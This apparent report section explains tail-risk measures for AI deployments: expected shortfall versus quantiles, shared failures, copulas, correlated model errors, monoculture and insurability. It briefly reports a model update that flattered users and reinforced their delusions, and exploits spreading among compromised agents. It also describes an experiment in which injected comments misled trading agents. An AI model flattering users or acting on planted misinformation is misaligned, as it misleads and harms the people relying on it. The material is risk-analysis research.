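- Employees' errors are correlated according to a model that banks use for loans that default together.
- AI-assisted hiring makes the workforce think more alike, and people who think alike make similar errors.
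- Employees become less skilled as they rely on AI. Average skill falls from 0.59 to 0.49 over five years, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These assumptions largely guarantee that the tail gets worse, so the simulation mainly shows how large the effect could be if they hold. Hatmi calls it a stress test rather than a forecast, and acknowledges that the evidence linking similar thinking to similar errors comes from laboratory experiments, not companies' hiring records. Whether average errors fall also depends on the staff. Adopting AI raised average errors by 23% for employees who are right about 80% of the time on tasks where the AI is right only 55% of the time.

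The level of the quantile matters here as much as it did for A and B. Losses mostly stayed below 600 in ordinary quarters and exceeded 1,100 in crisis quarters. Since crises occur in 8% of quarters, the 95% quantile falls among the crisis losses, but the 90% quantile falls among the ordinary ones, and a manager who tracked it would not see the danger. Even a manager who tracked the 95% quantile could easily miss the danger by relying on past results, because there is about a 51% chance that two years pass without a crisis quarter.

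Hatmi also simulated ways to reduce the tail risk. Spreading the work over several AI providers lowered worst-case exposure by about 15%. Requiring employees to record their own judgement before consulting the AI had a larger effect, cutting the 94% rise in the adjusted metric to 39%. It also reduced the gain in work completed from 25% to 10%, so a company that looked only at output would probably drop the requirement.

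## Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, with the chosen level setting what share of cases to include. At the 95% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The 95% quantile shows only where those cases begin, while expected shortfall also depends on how large their losses are.

Write x_u for the quantile of the loss at level u. Expected shortfall at level q is the average of all the quantiles from q up to 100%:

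ES_q = (1 / (1 − q)) × ∫ x_u du, with u running from q to 1.

*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) defines expected shortfall this way. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, defines it more simply as the average of all potential losses greater than the quantile. The two definitions agree for smooth loss distributions but can differ when a single loss value has a lot of probability, as it does for System B.

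B's 95% quantile is zero. Its losses greater than zero average $1 billion, and its losses of zero or more average $10 million, but neither figure is the average of the worst 5% of years. Those years consist of the 1% in which the disaster happens and another 4% in which B loses nothing, so B's expected shortfall is

(1% × $1 billion + 4% × $0) / 5% = $200 million.

System A loses $10 million every year, so its expected shortfall is $10 million at every level.

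| Level | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the expected loss) | $10 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 95% | $10 million | $200 million |
| 99% and above | $10 million | $1 billion |

By expected shortfall, B looks worse than A at every level above zero, whereas the quantile ranking flips near 99%. It is also less sensitive than the quantile to a small error in B's chance of disaster. Lowering that chance from 1.01% to 0.99% reduces B's 99% expected shortfall only from $1 billion to $990 million. If the disaster cost $100 billion instead, B's 95% expected shortfall would rise to $20 billion.

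The choice of level can still decide other comparisons. A system with a 5% chance of losing $250 million looks worse than B at 95% and much better at 99%. If the loss were $200 million instead, the system would tie with B at 95%, because expected shortfall weights losses inside the tail by their probability, just as expected loss weights all losses.

Expected shortfall is also not very sensitive to everyday harm. For the retailer's refund agent, expected shortfall at the 95% level is about $1.2 million, nearly all of it from the 3% chance of a $2 million loss. If ordinary wrong refunds doubled from $20,000 to $40,000 a year, the expected loss would rise by 24%, but the expected shortfall would rise by less than 1%.

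### Credit for diversification

Take the two deployments that each have a 4% chance of losing 100. For one of them, the worst 5% of years contain 4% with a loss of 100 and 1% with no loss, so its expected shortfall is 80. If the two are independent, both fail in 0.16% of years, and the other 4.84% of the worst years have a single failure:

(0.16% × 200 + 4.84% × 100) / 5% = 103.2.

| | One deployment | Two that always fail together | Two that are independent |
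|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

A manager who used expected shortfall would choose the independent systems, which the 95% quantile made look worse.

The expected shortfall of two deployments combined is at most the sum of their separate expected shortfalls, so it can never penalise diversification in the way that quantiles can. Over the worst 5% of years for the combined total, the average total is the sum of the two deployments' average losses in those years. Each deployment's average over those years is at most its average over its own worst 5% of years.

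The same reasoning can be used to divide the total expected shortfall among deployments. As Emmer and colleagues explain, a deployment's contribution is its average loss over the cases in which the total loss is at its worst, and the contributions add up to the total expected shortfall. Suppose a company runs three deployments, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. Two share a model and always fail together, and the third is independent. The 95% expected shortfall of the total loss is 183.2. The two that share a model contribute 80 each, and the third contributes 23.2, even though all three have the same expected loss and each would have an expected shortfall of 80 on its own. The company would learn that it has most to gain from separating the two that share a model.

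### Coherence, and harm that money cannot offset

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Expected shortfall is coherent. One of the four properties is subadditivity, which quantiles lack. The other three are:

- *Monotonicity*: if one system loses at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its risk figure is at least as high.
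- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain loss of $5 million raises the figure by $5 million, and setting aside $5 million lowers it by the same amount.
- *Homogeneity*: doubling every loss doubles the figure.

Artzner and colleagues treated a position's risk as the least extra capital that would make it acceptable to a regulator. Nobody can hold a reserve of lives, so the properties they required of a risk measure may not all make sense for deaths or other harms that money cannot offset.

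Monotonicity does. It's hard to see how a system that kills at least as many people whatever happens could be less risky.

Translation invariance is more doubtful. Suppose a medical AI system will certainly save 50 lives a year and has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. The 95% expected shortfall of the deaths is 200, and translation invariance lets us subtract the 50 lives saved to get 150. This treats the lives saved as offsetting the deaths of other people. Someone who cares only about the total number of lives might accept that, but others would say that a benefit to one group doesn't reduce the risk to another. An analyst can avoid the dispute by reporting benefits and harms separately.

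Without homogeneity, switching from dollars to cents would change some comparisons. But homogeneity conflicts with the view that a disaster is more than twice as bad if it kills twice as many people, a view that seems to underlie the Dutch limits on nuclear accidents. As with expected loss, a regulator can account for this view by counting the further harm that a disaster causes.

Subadditivity requires only that the separate losses add up to the total. It holds because two deployments need not have their worst years at the same time, so it applies to deaths even though they have no equivalent of one unit's profits offsetting another's losses. When harms make each other worse, as with the two hospitals that rely on each other in an emergency, the analyst has to include the interaction in the losses first.

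Some finance researchers question subadditivity even for financial risk. In *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, Kou and Peng (2014) argue that a merger can create risk, citing Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch. They also argue that splitting up a company can stop one unit's losses from bankrupting the rest, and that a subadditive capital rule may encourage banks to merge until they are too big to fail. These arguments are a good reason to count the harm from bankruptcy, but not a strong reason to prefer a measure that can make two independent systems look riskier than one shared system.

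### Why bank regulators changed their measure

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held too little capital against trading losses, according to FSI's *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary for bank supervisors. The rules based this capital on a 99% quantile of losses over ten days. If a bank sold protection against a rare crash and the chance of having to pay stayed below 1%, the deal might add nothing to the quantile, however large the payment.

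The Basel Committee (2016) replaced the quantile with expected shortfall, calculated for a period of market stress, to ensure "prudent capture of 'tail risk'". It also replaced the fixed ten-day horizon with varying horizons, to allow for assets that are hard to sell in a crisis. The Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, which later replaced the 2016 standard, still uses expected shortfall.

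Replacing the 99% quantile with the 97.5% expected shortfall did not relax the capital requirement, even though the level is lower. If losses are normally distributed, the 99% quantile is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.338, so the two rules require almost the same capital. The new rule requires more when the tail is heavier. For a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2, the 97.5% expected shortfall is about 26% higher than the 99% quantile, and with an exponent of 1.1 it is nearly five times as high.

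### How much depends on the far tail

Emmer and colleagues favour expected shortfall but concede that checking it to a given level of certainty takes more data than checking a quantile. A bank with 250 trading days a year gets only about six observations a year in the worst 2.5%. Twenty years of annual losses from an AI system would include just one observation in the worst 5%.

The disadvantage can disappear in a simulation, where new data are easy to generate. Emmer and colleagues point out that with 100,000 simulated years, the 99% expected shortfall is an average of 1,000 values, while the 99% quantile depends on the few values around the 99,000th. However, extra simulated years reduce only random error, so the result can still be wrong if the loss model is wrong.

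One extreme observation can also dominate the average. Suppose the worst 50 of 1,000 recorded losses average $2 million, and the largest then turns out to be $1 billion higher than recorded. The 95% expected shortfall rises from $2 million to $22 million, but the 95% quantile stays the same. Emmer and colleagues reply that the largest insurance claims are real losses, not measurement errors, and that insurers may well record them more accurately than small ones. This reply is less convincing for AI incidents when the loss figures come from news reports or rough estimates.

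A third objection is that expected shortfall is infinite whenever the expected loss is. It can also be very sensitive when the expected loss is finite. For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the quantile x_u is proportional to (1 − u)^(−1/α). Averaging this from level q upwards gives

ES_q = x_q × α / (α − 1).

The ratio of expected shortfall to the quantile is therefore the same at every level. For incidents that cost at least $10,000 each, the figures at the 99.9% level are:

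| Tail exponent α | Quantile | Ratio α / (α − 1) | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $316,000 | 2 | $632,000 |
| 1.5 | $1 million | 3 | $3 million |
| 1.1 | $5.3 million | 11 | $59 million |
| 1.05 | $7.2 million | 21 | $151 million |

Changing the exponent from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the quantile by 35% and multiplies the expected shortfall by about 2.6. Few data sets on AI incidents could distinguish these two exponents. An analyst who reports expected shortfall for such losses should therefore show how it changes with the exponent.

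### The median of the tail

Kou and Peng propose replacing the average of the tail with its median, which they call median shortfall. The median of the worst 5% of cases has 2.5% of all cases above it, so the 95% median shortfall is the 97.5% quantile. In general, median shortfall at level q is the quantile at level (1 + q)/2.

They argue that median shortfall is less sensitive than expected shortfall to the choice of model. They fitted two models to the daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1980 to 2012, one based on a bell curve and the other on a distribution with heavier tails, and used each to forecast the tail of one-day losses on a $1 million portfolio. At the 97.5% level, switching to the heavier-tailed model raised expected shortfall by $2,104, from $20,586 to $22,690, and median shortfall by $1,111, from $19,715 to $20,826. They also prove that, among measures that satisfy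 certain economic axioms, only the mean and the quantiles let an analyst score competing forecasts directly, a property called elicitability.

A serious weakness of median shortfall is that it can ignore the size of a rare disaster. System B's median shortfall is zero at every level up to 98%, and it would still be zero if the loss from its disaster were a hundred times as large. Kou and Peng reply that expected shortfall can also miss a growing disaster. They construct a series of distributions in which the worst loss becomes larger but less likely, so that expected shortfall never changes. But if the loss grows while its probability stays the same, expected shortfall rises.

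Median shortfall is a quantile, so it can still penalise diversification. Kou and Peng note that one well-known example of this problem disappears at levels above 98%. However, the problem returns at 99% for two independent deployments that each have a 0.6% chance of failure.

One argument against expected shortfall seems to depend on treating death as an infinite loss. A pedestrian has a tiny chance of being hit by a car, so the expected shortfall of a walk would be infinite and the person should never go out, while the median shortfall would be finite. If we instead value a death at $15 million, close to FMCSA's cost for a fatal truck crash, and the chance of dying on one walk is one in ten million, the 95% expected shortfall is $30.

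Emmer and colleagues compare expected shortfall with the quantile, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and the *expectile*. The expectile is the threshold at which the average amount by which losses exceed it equals the average amount by which they fall below it, after giving more weight to the excess. With a weight of 95% on the excess and 5% on the amount below, System B's expectile is about $161 million.

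| Property | Variance | Quantile | Expected shortfall | Expectile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives no diversification credit when losses always rise and fall together | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes little after small measurement errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitable | No | Yes | No | Yes |

No measure has all four properties. Emmer and colleagues conclude that expected shortfall seems the best in practice. They think it often does little harm that quantiles are not subadditive, and consider it more serious that quantiles do not reflect the losses beyond them. Expectiles are harder to interpret and can make deployments whose losses have the same cause look more diversified than they are, which would be a particular problem for AI systems that share a model.

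### SHARP: ranking models by their worst answers

In January 2026, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used expected shortfall to rank 11 language models by the social harm in their answers. The procedure was:

1. Give every model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and collect one answer to each.
2. Have three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, without knowing which model wrote it.
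3. Convert the ratings into four scores between 0 and 1, h₁ to h₄, using a formula that leans towards the harshest judge.
4. Combine them into one risk score for the answer: −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄).
5. For each model, average the risk score over its worst 5% of prompts.

The logarithm gives a lot of weight to scores near 1. Raising one of the four scores from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much to the risk score as raising it from 0 to 0.9.

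Six of the models show the pattern. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the share of the overall average that comes from the worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Average over all prompts | Average over worst 5% | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.209 | 5.29 | 22% |
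| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues' results don't support their claim that averages hide tail risk and that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. Ranking the 11 models by average and by tail score gives the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap second and third place (a rank correlation of 0.99). Wherever one model's tail score is at least twice another's, its average is at least 2.8 times as high. The averages also differ more in relative terms, with the highest almost 14 times the lowest, compared with five times for the tail scores.

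The paper also describes a "decision flip" between GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek Chat, whose averages are close. But GPT-OSS-120B ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both measures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between their tail scores includes zero.

The tail score is uncertain because it uses only about 45 prompts, the worst 5% of 901. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 to 10.2 for the tail score and from 2.0 to 2.3 for the average. Abhishek and colleagues could still distinguish 44 of the 55 pairs of models by their tail scores, and they sensibly recommend sorting models into tiers instead of relying on exact ranks.

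The tail scores are more useful for finding out what goes wrong. Abhishek and colleagues divided each score among the four kinds of harm, much as a company can divide expected shortfall among its deployments. Bias accounted for 44% of Llama 3.3 70B's tail score, while unreliable claims made up the largest share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, at 33%. The two developers would therefore have different problems to fix first.

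Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that none of the scores is an estimate of real harm. The judges' ratings have no established link to injuries or financial losses, and the conversion to numbers assumes that each step on a ten-point severity scale is equally large. They say that only the order of the resulting scores is meaningful, but an average also depends on the distances between them. Combining the same four scores in another way moves Qwen3-235B from fifth place to third. A model can also score well by refusing to answer. Two of the judges were also among the models tested, although removing any one judge reversed the order of at most three of the 55 pairs.

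Even if the scores did measure harm, SHARP's tail would be the wrong one for cumulative risk, because it consists of the worst 5% of prompts, whereas the expected shortfall of aggregate loss concerns the worst 5% of years. Suppose people sent a model a million such prompts a year, chosen independently from the same mix. Every year would include about 50,000 from the worst 5%, and the total score would hardly vary from year to year. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average total over the worst 5% of years would be less than 1% above that of an ordinary year. Ranking models by annual expected shortfall would then be almost the same as ranking them by average score. The two rankings could differ substantially if something made many answers go wrong in the same year.

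## Failures shared by many deployments

In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it a week later after many people found that it reinforced users' delusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, uses the episode to illustrate how a change at one provider can reach every product that depends on it. This is a *shared failure*, in which one cause makes many deployments fail together. Shared failures leave the sum of expected losses unchanged, but they can make the worst years far worse.

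### The same average with three different tails

Suppose a thousand AI deployments each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, and each failure costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million. Consider three ways in which the failures could be related:

- *Independent*: each deployment fails or not regardless of the others.
- *Half shared*: there is a 0.5% chance that a shared cause, such as a faulty model update, makes all thousand fail. In other years, each has about a 0.5% chance of failing on its own.
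- *Fully shared*: there is a 1% chance that all thousand fail, and otherwise none do.

| | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of losing more than $100 million | Almost 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 99% quantile | $18 million | $12 million | $0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $19 million | $506 million | $1 billion |

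In the half-shared case, the worst 1% of years consist of the 0.5% in which everything fails and another 0.5% with about 12.6 separate failures on average. The expected shortfall is therefore

(0.5% × $1 billion + 0.5% × $12.6 million) / 1% ≈ $506 million.

The 99% quantile falls as more of the risk becomes shared, so it again makes one shared system look safer than independent ones.

Past losses can be just as misleading. In the half-shared case, there is a 95% chance that ten years pass without the shared failure. The operator would then see average losses of about $5 million a year, half the true expected loss, and no sign that the deployments could fail together.

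### The variance that diversification cannot remove

Variance shows how much of the risk remains as the number of deployments grows. Let each of N deployments have a loss with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the total is the sum of N separate variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average loss per deployment:

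(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but ρσ², the variance floor, stays the same. In the half-shared case, ρ is about 0.5, and the average loss per deployment has a standard deviation of about $70,000, even with a million deployments. If failures were independent, the standard deviation would fall from about $3,100 with a thousand deployments to $100 with a million.

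The formula also shows how many independent deployments would give the same variance:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand deployments diversify risk about as well as two independent ones, and even at 0.01, only about as well as 91. New deployments can lower the floor on risk if they reduce the average correlation, for example by using different models and software.

### Copulas and tail dependence

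Correlation alone doesn't determine how often extreme losses coincide. To model that, analysts often use a *copula*, which describes how losses are related separately from how large each one tends to be. If F₁ and F₂ are the distributions of two deployments' losses, the copula C combines them into a joint distribution:

P(L₁ ≤ x and L₂ ≤ y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)).

An analyst can keep each deployment's loss distribution fixed and change only the copula. Perrier's simulation of a delivery business also uses a copula to link losses.

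The most familiar choice is the Gaussian copula, which relates losses the way correlated bell-curve variables are related. The t-copula is similar but makes joint extremes more common, especially when its degrees-of-freedom parameter is low. The next table gives the chance that one deployment has an extreme year, given that another does. Both copulas have a correlation parameter of 0.5, and the t-copula has four degrees of freedom.

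| An extreme year means a loss above the | Independent | Gaussian copula | t-copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99% quantile | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9% quantile | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit as the level approaches 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The limit in the last row is the coefficient of upper *tail dependence*. For a Gaussian copula it is zero at any correlation below 1, but *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that this does not mean complete independence in the tail. At the 99.9% level, a joint extreme is still about 50 times as likely under the Gaussian copula as under independence, so *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) exaggerates slightly when it says that extreme losses seem to occur independently far enough into the tail.

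The difference matters if a faulty update can disable most deployments at once. A Gaussian copula fitted to ordinary years would greatly underestimate the probability of that event. Banks face a similar problem when borrowers default together, yet their capital rules use a Gaussian copula, according to *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014). *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) cites the copula's lack of tail dependence as one reason people have blamed it for the 2007 financial crisis.

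An analyst who switches to a t-copula still has to choose how much tail dependence to assume. Few data sets contain enough joint extremes to estimate it, so for AI, listing the possible shared causes and estimating the probability of each may be more informative.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

The expected shortfall of the total loss has a simple upper bound, even if nobody knows how failures are related. Expected shortfall is subadditive, which means that the total's expected shortfall cannot exceed the sum of those for the individual deployments. Each of the thousand deployments has a 99% expected shortfall of $1 million, so the total's is at most $1 billion. It reaches $1 billion if all the deployments fail together.

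Lowering the bound because measured correlations are small can be unsafe, as De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher (2024) prove in *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty*. If even a slight positive correlation is possible, losses may look independent up to some level and move together perfectly beyond it. Above that level, the worst-case expected shortfall for identically distributed losses is still the full sum.

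De Vecchi and colleagues' example has 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default, which matches the thousand deployments. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that all of them fail together, and failures are otherwise independent, the correlation between any two is just under 0.1. De Vecchi and colleagues find that the worst-case 99.9% quantile is 50 times the figure for years without the joint failure. The 99% expected shortfall would be about $116 million, six times the independent figure. Twenty years of records would have a 98% chance of not including the joint failure.

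Adding separate quantiles gives no such bound. Each deployment's 99% quantile is zero, so the sum is zero, but the total's 99% quantile is $18 million when failures are independent. The total's quantile is also not always highest when all the deployments fail together. Suppose there is a 1.001% chance that exactly 999 deployments fail, with the one that doesn't fail chosen at random, and that otherwise none fail. Each deployment still has a 1% chance of failing, but the total's 99% quantile is $999 million, whereas it would be zero if all thousand could only fail together.

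*Weak comonotonicity* (2018) gives the general result that losses that always rise and fall together maximise the expected shortfall of the total, but not its quantile. The worst-case quantile is often very hard to calculate, but the sum of the separate expected shortfalls gives a quick upper bound, because a quantile is never larger than the expected shortfall at the same level.

The bound leaves a wide range. Expected shortfall cannot be below expected loss, so for the thousand deployments it lies between $10 million and $1 billion. An analyst needs evidence about shared causes of failure to narrow that range.

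### An expected-shortfall floor for fleets of agents

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a shared shock also puts a floor under expected shortfall. They write the harm from agent k as

L_k = a_k J + ξ_k,

where J is a shock that hits all the agents and a_k measures how strongly it affects agent k. The theorem assumes that:

- J equals a fixed amount M with probability p and is otherwise zero;
- the average of the a_k approaches 1 as the number of agents grows;
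- the agents' own losses ξ_k are independent of one another and of the shock, and share one distribution with mean μ and finite variance;
- p is no larger than 1 − τ, the share of cases that expected shortfall covers at level τ.

As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss then approaches

Mp / (1 − τ) + μ.

By the law of large numbers, the agents' own losses average out to μ, leaving a loss of μ in ordinary years and M + μ in years with the shock. The worst fraction 1 − τ of years includes every year with the shock, so the shock contributes Mp / (1 − τ) to that fraction's average loss.

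With M at $1 million, p at 0.5%, μ at $5,000 and τ at 99%, the floor is $505,000 per agent, or $505 million for a thousand agents, which is very close to the half-shared case. The expected loss is $10,000 per agent, and adding agents never brings the floor down to that level.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that respond to one another. If each agent's harm rises by a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, both the expected loss and the floor grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 doubles them. Without a shared shock, this interaction raises the average loss but does not create tail risk in a large fleet.

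Average losses rise if agents rely on each other more under stress. Suppose each agent's own losses average $10,000, and λ is normally 0.2 but rises to 0.8 in the most stressful 1% of years. The average loss is then $12,500 in ordinary years and $50,000 in stressful ones, even if no two agents share a model. Splitting the fleet into groups that experience stress at different times reduces this risk.

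Failures can also spread from agent to agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, the spread depends on how many other agents one compromised agent infects on average. If each agent is connected to ten others and an exploit has a 20% chance of crossing each connection, that number is 2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of a large fleet. If differences between the agents cut the chance to 9%, the number falls to 0.9 and outbreaks stay small. Dividing the fleet into isolated groups also limits the spread, unless an attacker starts an outbreak in every group.

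Nagaraj and Lee state that their numerical parameters are illustrative and that fitting the model to real deployments remains an open problem. The theorem takes the probability p of a shared shock as given and does not estimate it. Their stronger claim, that monitoring cannot lower the floor for irreversible harm, assumes that detection comes only after the harmful action. A check that blocks the action beforehand would count as prevention in their model.

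### Evidence that AI models fail together

Several studies have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with five independent programs.

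The overlap is greater when agents use the same model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on one model had an average error correlation of 0.68. By the formula above, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone.

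Models from different companies can also have highly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures overstate how similarly the models reason, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. An event that surprises everyone therefore gives all three models an error in the same direction.

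Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examine this problem more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose half of all questions are easy and two models always get them right, while each model independently gets 20% of the hard ones wrong. Each model then has an overall error rate of 10%. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 1% of them. They are both wrong on 2%, because all their errors fall in the same hard half.

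When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in a data set of 72 language models, much of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But the adjustment can also hide real similarity. When they included only OpenAI's models, questions that those models all got wrong looked difficult, and the measured correlation fell to the level of noise. It rose again as they added models from other companies.

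This dispute matters for deciding whether shared training causes the shared failures. It matters less for aggregate loss, because two deployments that fail on the same hard question cause the same damage whether or not they share a flaw. A bigger problem is that these studies give every model the same questions. A hospital's booking agent and a retailer's refund agent rarely receive the same input, so a correlation of 0.7 on a shared test does not imply the same correlation between their annual losses.

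### Trading agents with the same information

In financial markets, many agents do see the same inputs. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value.

Ross and colleagues removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap could explain, then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated for each pair of models. More capable pairs had higher correlations. This association had a p-value of 0.001 when capability was measured by people's preferences between chatbot answers and averaged over the pair. Average capability and whether the models came from the same company together accounted for 47.5% of the variation between pairs. Measuring capability with a knowledge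 and reasoning test instead gave a slightly stronger result.

The p-values are probably too small. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can shift six data points. A better test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models and count how often the shuffled scores produce an equally strong relationship. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlations even if they had the same underlying tendencies.

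Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how correlated their failures were, and Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlation. But the study has little power to test this because it includes so few same-company pairs. Its appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, which makes four pairs. The text gives the number of models as seven, and leaving out any one of the eight would leave only three pairs.

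The variance floor across the models was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so even an unlimited number of such models would reduce variance only about as much as two independent ones. Ross and colleagues checked the floor by repeatedly drawing groups from the same set of models, which confirms the arithmetic but cannot show that other models would have the same floor.

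The study also doesn't establish that the floor rises with capability. The floor is ρσ², and better models may have a smaller σ². If ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while σ² falls from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor halves from 0.012 to 0.006.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each simulation, agents running on one model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew. With no noise traders, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

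In another set of simulations, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower estimate. At full participation, the gap between price and value reached five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. The share of trades that moved the price towards the true value was 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini, compared with 100% for all three when the comments were neutral.

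These simulations show that agreement between agents can reduce losses when the agents are right and increase losses when they are wrong. They provide much less evidence on whether using different models would help, because each simulated market contained only one model. The experimenters also supplied the shared error themselves, and agents running on different models might have believed the same comments. An operator worried about this kind of failure may therefore gain more from diversifying agents' information sources than from diversifying their models.

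### The dispute over monoculture

Critics of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, worry about people being repeatedly excluded as well as about catastrophic losses. If every employer screens applicants with the same system, an applicant it undervalues may be rejected by all of them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites evidence that systems built on shared components tend to exclude the same people.

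Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this argument overlooks the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one may change which ten. An applicant whom one firm ranks second may well get an offer from the next, since the top candidate is no longer available.

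Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Separate algorithms make different mistakes, so together they can find good candidates that one alone would miss. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms with independent estimates of each applicant's quality hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. But firms did best when they all used the average of the independent estimates. This is also a monoculture, though Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that such a system may be impractical to build.

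Hedden and Raghavan's defence does not carry over easily to accidents. A fixed number of jobs limits how many applicants a shared algorithm can exclude, but nothing similar limits how many companies' agents can leak customer data in the same week. They focus on settings that resemble hiring and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

The point about combined systems applies to accidents too, because a combined system may be more reliable than the separate ones it replaces. If the thousand deployments, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, all moved to a combined system with a 0.2% chance of failing everywhere at once, expected loss would fall from $10 million to $2 million, but the 99% expected shortfall would rise from $19 million to $200 million. To match the independent systems on expected shortfall, the combined system would need a failure probability about one-fiftieth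 of theirs.

### Why insurers treat shared failures differently

Insurers can cover many separate accidents because the total is fairly predictable. Suppose an insurer covers the thousand deployments and keeps enough in reserve to pay the 99% expected shortfall, at a cost of five cents a year per dollar. Ignoring other costs, it would have to charge about $11,000 per deployment if failures were independent, $35,000 if they were half shared and $60,000 if they were fully shared. The expected claim is $10,000 in each case, and many customers would refuse to pay six times that amount.

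Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly public descriptions rather than signed contracts. They judged that false statements by a chatbot meet all six of their criteria for insurability. They judged that the risk of many customers depending on the same underlying model fails three, because losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit, and a price that suits both sides is hard to find. None of the products publicly offered cover for losses that accumulate across many customers through a shared model.

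Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. They also identify shared causes that using several providers would not remove:

- a cloud company's outage could disable agents that run on different models;
- attackers could exploit a weakness in software that nearly all agents use;
- a court ruling could make many companies liable for the same practice.

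Some features of the market reduce the danger of shared failures. Providers offer several families of models with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies often fix flaws quickly. A backup is most useful in an outage, when the failure is obvious. It helps much less when a model keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers, because people may not realise they need to switch.

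Trout and colleagues write that insurers currently manage these risks by excluding events such as large outages at model providers and by limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. Companies and their customers still bear the excluded losses, so an estimate of aggregate loss based on insurance claims would miss some of the largest shared failures.

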